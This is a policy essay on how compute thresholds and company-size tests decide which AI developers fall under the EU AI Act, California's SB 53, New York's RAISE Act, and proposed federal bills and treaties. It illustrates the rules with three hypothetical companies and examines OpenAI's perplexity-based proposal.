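The European threshold of 10^25 operations applies to a model's cumulative compute, so a developer cannot avoid it by training in stages. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later adds 3 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts the model over the threshold. A company cannot avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the responsible company, or "provider", as the one that develops the model or pays someone else to, and puts it on the market under its own name.

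Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's finished model counts as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original developer adds is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties continue.

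Because the limit is a ratio, it grows with the compute used to train the original model. A company can add up to 10^26 operations to a model that took 3 × 10^26 without becoming a provider. Another company that trains a much weaker model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 operations has all the duties that come with systemic risk.

A third of the original training compute is also far more than a developer needs to change what a model can do. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining and made the model far better at mathematics. If another company had done that work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed under the limit. The rule also applies to each modifier separately. Three companies could each add 30 per cent of the original compute in turn, almost doubling the total, and apparently none of them would become a provider.

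The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the Commission can judge modifications case by case. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the limit. It also notes that the ratio is hard to apply when nobody outside the original company knows how much compute it used. A modifier can instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary general-purpose models, or a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

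The high limit exempts the many small businesses that adapt a model for their own customers. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, because it may know little about how the original developer built the model. Under the guidelines, if a foreign developer forbids the use of its model in Europe and a company sells a product containing the model there anyway, that company becomes the provider.

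### Designation and rebuttal

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must also adjust the threshold when technology changes. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that the model is not among the most capable. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so it is risky for a provider to wait for an answer before complying.

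These powers let officials correct both kinds of threshold error, one model at a time. They could designate an efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and exempt an inefficient one trained with 3 × 10^25. But both decisions compare a model with the best current models, so as those improve, a model that was among the best in 2025 may qualify for exemption although it is no less dangerous than before. Sara Hooker's proposal to regulate a top percentile of models had the same weakness.

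Designation also depends on officials finding out about a model that its developer had no duty to report. They then need evidence strong enough to overcome any objection from the developer. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The United States designated models more directly in June 2026, with an export order that named particular Claude models. An order that names a model needs no proxy and leaves little doubt about what it covers. But unlike a published threshold, it requires officials to decide again whenever the developer releases a new version, and it leaves a rival's equally capable model unrestricted until they name that too. A threshold also gives a developer some warning before it trains a model, whereas a customer abroad who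 builds a product on a model has no similar way to foresee that a government will name it.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the main training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

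California's SB 53, as enacted, requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model on matters such as its intended uses. Developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly on dangers from models they use internally.

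The affiliate rule stops a rich company from avoiding the revenue test by placing its largest model in a subsidiary with no sales. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests the definition could include major investors. An investor with a small stake and no say in the business would presumably not count, even if it had paid for most of the chips.

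In California, however, affiliates count only towards revenue. Whether someone is a frontier developer depends on the compute that "the person has used". Suppose two subsidiaries of one company each spend 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, one after the other. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither subsidiary has used that much itself. A court might well treat them as one developer, and no company is known to have split training this way. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rules out such a split more clearly, because it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

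New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also requires large developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold, to register with a new state office, name their main owners and share the cost of running the office. The fewer large developers there are, the more each one pays. Small developers must also report incidents, but the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation apply only to large ones.

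The New York law takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam's overview of the emerging rules, *United States*, Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as frameworks inspired by California's. The audits could matter for thresholds as well as safety, since an auditor with access to a company's records can check a compute figure that outsiders can only guess.

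### New York's lost distillation clause

As first passed, the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distillation cost more than $5 million, however few operations that took (Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026)). The clause did not require anyone to add the frontier model's operations to the distilled model's, so it was easier to apply than an aggregation rule when the frontier model belonged to another company that kept its compute secret.

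The clause would still have missed cheap copies. At the 2024 chip prices that Heim and Koessler used, its $5 million minimum would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations, so a student model trained with 10^24 would cost only about $700,000. The law's definition of distillation also required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, which officials would have had to judge.

The amendments of March 2026 removed the clause, along with the rule that a frontier model had to cost more than $100 million, as Cooley confirms. They also replaced the test for large companies. The original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on the computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total. The amended test is based on revenue, so a laboratory with a huge computing budget but no revenue no longer counts as large.

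According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed California's bill before it passed by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's technology department reviews the definitions each year and advises the legislature. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Compute meets the first criterion well, but outside estimates of it can be far wrong, as Anthropic's disclosure about its own training runs showed.

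A review was already clearly needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The threshold stays at 10^26, however efficient training becomes, until the legislature acts on the department's advice.

### Three developers under the same laws

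Three invented companies show how differently the laws apply.

The first company has $3 billion of revenue and a general-purpose model that is as good as any on the market but took only 8 × 10^25 operations to train. It has never trained a larger one. In Europe the model is at eight times the threshold, and the company could hardly claim that it lacked advanced capabilities. In California and New York the company is not a frontier developer, so it need not publish a safety plan or report an accident. Some of the best real models are also below the state threshold, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which took less than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one model above that level has duties under the state laws, but mainly for that model.

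The second is a start-up with $40 million of revenue that has raised enough money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at the 2024 prices. Europe treats it like the rich company, although the start-up can try to show that its model performs poorly for its size. In California and New York it has only the basic duties. New York's original law, which used a spending test, would have covered it in full. Even if its model brings in $2 billion in 2027, the start-up will not be a large frontier developer until 2028, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

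The third company has $2 billion of revenue and takes an open model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which makes the model much better at finding flaws in software. The added training is 15 per cent of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider in Europe. It is also not a frontier developer in California or New York, because it has not used 10^26 operations itself. If the original developer had made the same change, it would probably have had to publish a new report on a "substantially modified" model.

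| Law | Rich company, efficient model | Start-up, large model | Company that modifies an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission accepts its objection | No duties as a model provider |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered |
| SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |

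The modifier would have to use more than 6.7 × 10^25 operations to become a provider in Europe and more than 10^26 to become a frontier developer in the two states. Companies that only host a model or build applications on it are even further from these thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law does not count them as frontier developers.

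### Regulating the company

Lawmakers can deal with efficient models by regulating the companies that make them instead of counting training operations. Many of the dangers arise inside a company before it has a finished model to measure. Its staff may use an unreleased model to write code, or someone may steal the parameters. Training also no longer has a clear end, since developers keep improving a model with reinforcement learning and release several versions. A law that covers the whole company can require good security and careful testing without settling which version crossed which threshold.

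Companies also have less reason to shrink below a revenue threshold than below a compute threshold. Suppose a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of revenue and would spend $5 million a year complying with a law. By the formula for notches, it would gain by holding its revenue at the $500 million threshold only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than $525 million. A company that cuts its training compute by 5 per cent saves money and loses very little performance. Dean Ball made much the same point when he compared compute with the size of a bank.

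Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A supermarket chain has far more revenue than most AI laboratories, and a research company with billions from investors may have none, so a spending test suits such a company better. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several signs of size, including a $10 billion valuation, $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million of yearly research spending and 500 AI employees. It would apply only to companies that also control a highly capable system.

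The main objection to company tests is that a small company may build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies might one day need their own law. Falling costs make this more likely. A training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. If training methods become six times as efficient each year and the price of computation halves every two years, a company could match that model two years later for about $1 million. If the methods become only 2.5 times as efficient each year, it would cost about $5.6 million, and many companies with no revenue can afford either sum.

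How a law combines its tests therefore matters as much as the thresholds it sets. SB 53 imposes its full duties only on companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. A law that required only one of the two would also cover a rich company that trains its models with less compute and a start-up with little revenue that trains with more. It would cover many harmless businesses too, unless the revenue test counted only income from AI and the law imposed few duties on companies with weak models.

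California may go further. In November 2026 its government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, which are not yet law, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. A baseline with no minimum size would remove the start-up's advantage, but a two-person company would need to know what the standards required of it.

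### The federal dispute

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and the main proposals disagree about where regulation should start. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The original bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published a summary of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Under the revision, a state could cover models below the federal threshold.

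Two other proposals would restrict the companies they cover more heavily. According to Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Under rules like these, a misplaced threshold could delay a harmless model for months, or let a dangerous one go on sale without the approval its competitors needed.

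Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that builds on a framework it published in June 2026. The framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly income from AI exceeded $500 million or its spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion a year, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which the state laws treat as small. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, submit to outside review and report major incidents. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage.

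The draft bill sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised the threshold in October, writing that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models used about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that compliance would burden small developers most and so favour rich companies like Anthropic (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

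Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer a large amount. It cost about $7 million at 2024 prices and would cost perhaps half that by 2026, so a start-up could easily exceed it. But if the bill keeps the framework's money tests, the start-up would stay exempt until it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research. Sacks's objection is stronger when he says "eventually", because growth and inflation push more companies past a fixed dollar amount. Congress could index the amounts to inflation without raising the compute threshold.

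His comparison with 10^27 looks weaker since Anthropic disclosed a few days later that some of its most advanced models had used less than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would miss such models, while 10^25 would probably catch most of them. With the money tests in place, the lower threshold mainly affects efficient models from rich companies. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the efficient company in the earlier example, but Anthropic's framework would if enough of the company's revenue came from AI. The framework would exempt the start-up, even though its model used more compute.

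As Sacks suggests, Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules it can easily afford, but the money tests exempt most of the rivals he says the bill would burden. The dispute may last. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules but warns that divided government makes the content and timing of any law uncertain.

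### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model itself. In November 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits.

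To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability, *p*, that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens, and perplexity is the number *e* raised to that loss:

perplexity = *e*^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*).

If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.693 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If the probability is a quarter, the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a company would cross a limit when its model's perplexity fell below it.

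Perplexity reflects better pretraining methods, so the efficient company in the earlier example would gain no advantage from using fewer operations. But the measure depends on choices that an agreement would have to specify. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a model whose tokens are twice as long as another's makes half as many predictions on the same page. Two models that assign the same probability to the whole page could then have perplexities of 2 and 4. Testers can correct for this by measuring the loss per character, as long as they use the same text for every model and no developer has trained on it.

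Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on pacing AI development but objected that measuring how well a model predicts a test text largely misses the gains from reinforcement learning and is easy to manipulate. A company could, for instance, train a model to predict the text badly while keeping its other skills. An inspector who saw the model at several stages of training would be more likely to notice this.

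Perplexity also provides a later warning than compute. A developer can forecast it from smaller experiments, but a regulator can confirm it only by testing the trained model. It would be most useful alongside a compute threshold, to identify models that need closer review because they predict text unusually well for the compute used to train them. It would be of little use for assessing a biological model, which works with proteins or DNA.

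### Treaties with low limits

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop the development of more powerful AI altogether. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses a proposed international agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold, whereas most thresholds in AI law trigger duties when crossed. Countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let other countries verify that they complied.

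Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for controlling training because it is easier to detect than the use of a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run a copy of it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips, and a government could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that no model below it is dangerous or could be modified to become dangerous.

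If a treaty set the limit at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, inspectors would have to find groups of about 400 A100 chips, which could do that much training in three months at their rated speed. The limit would become less effective as better methods reduced the compute needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this compute falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 in about four years at the slowest rate, and in less than 14 months at the fastest. Lowering the limit each time would bring more chips under inspection, until a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a dangerous model.

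The agreement would therefore also restrict research into training more efficiently and spreading a training run across many sites. This would address the cause of drift instead of repeatedly moving the threshold, but inspectors might have to interview researchers regularly about their work, and it would become illegal to study much of what makes AI cheaper and more useful. AI systems that could do the research themselves would make these controls much harder to enforce.

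Barnett would still allow some training, such as small runs and those "aimed at narrow, safe domains". Chip monitors would check that only approved work was running. If approval required a licence, a developer would have to apply before training, as a government must before the IAEA exempts its nuclear material, so the regulator would at least know about the run. But a developer could try to exploit an exception for narrow models by describing a general model as a tool for one industry. A narrow model can also be dangerous in its own field, as some biological models may be, so a licensing authority would have to judge narrowness and safety separately.

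Existing models could stay in use, which would preserve much of AI's economic value. If countries stopped trusting the monitors, they might have to switch off their chips and let rivals inspect them. Military data centres would be especially difficult, because a government that kept inspectors out could not prove that it had no secret training programme.
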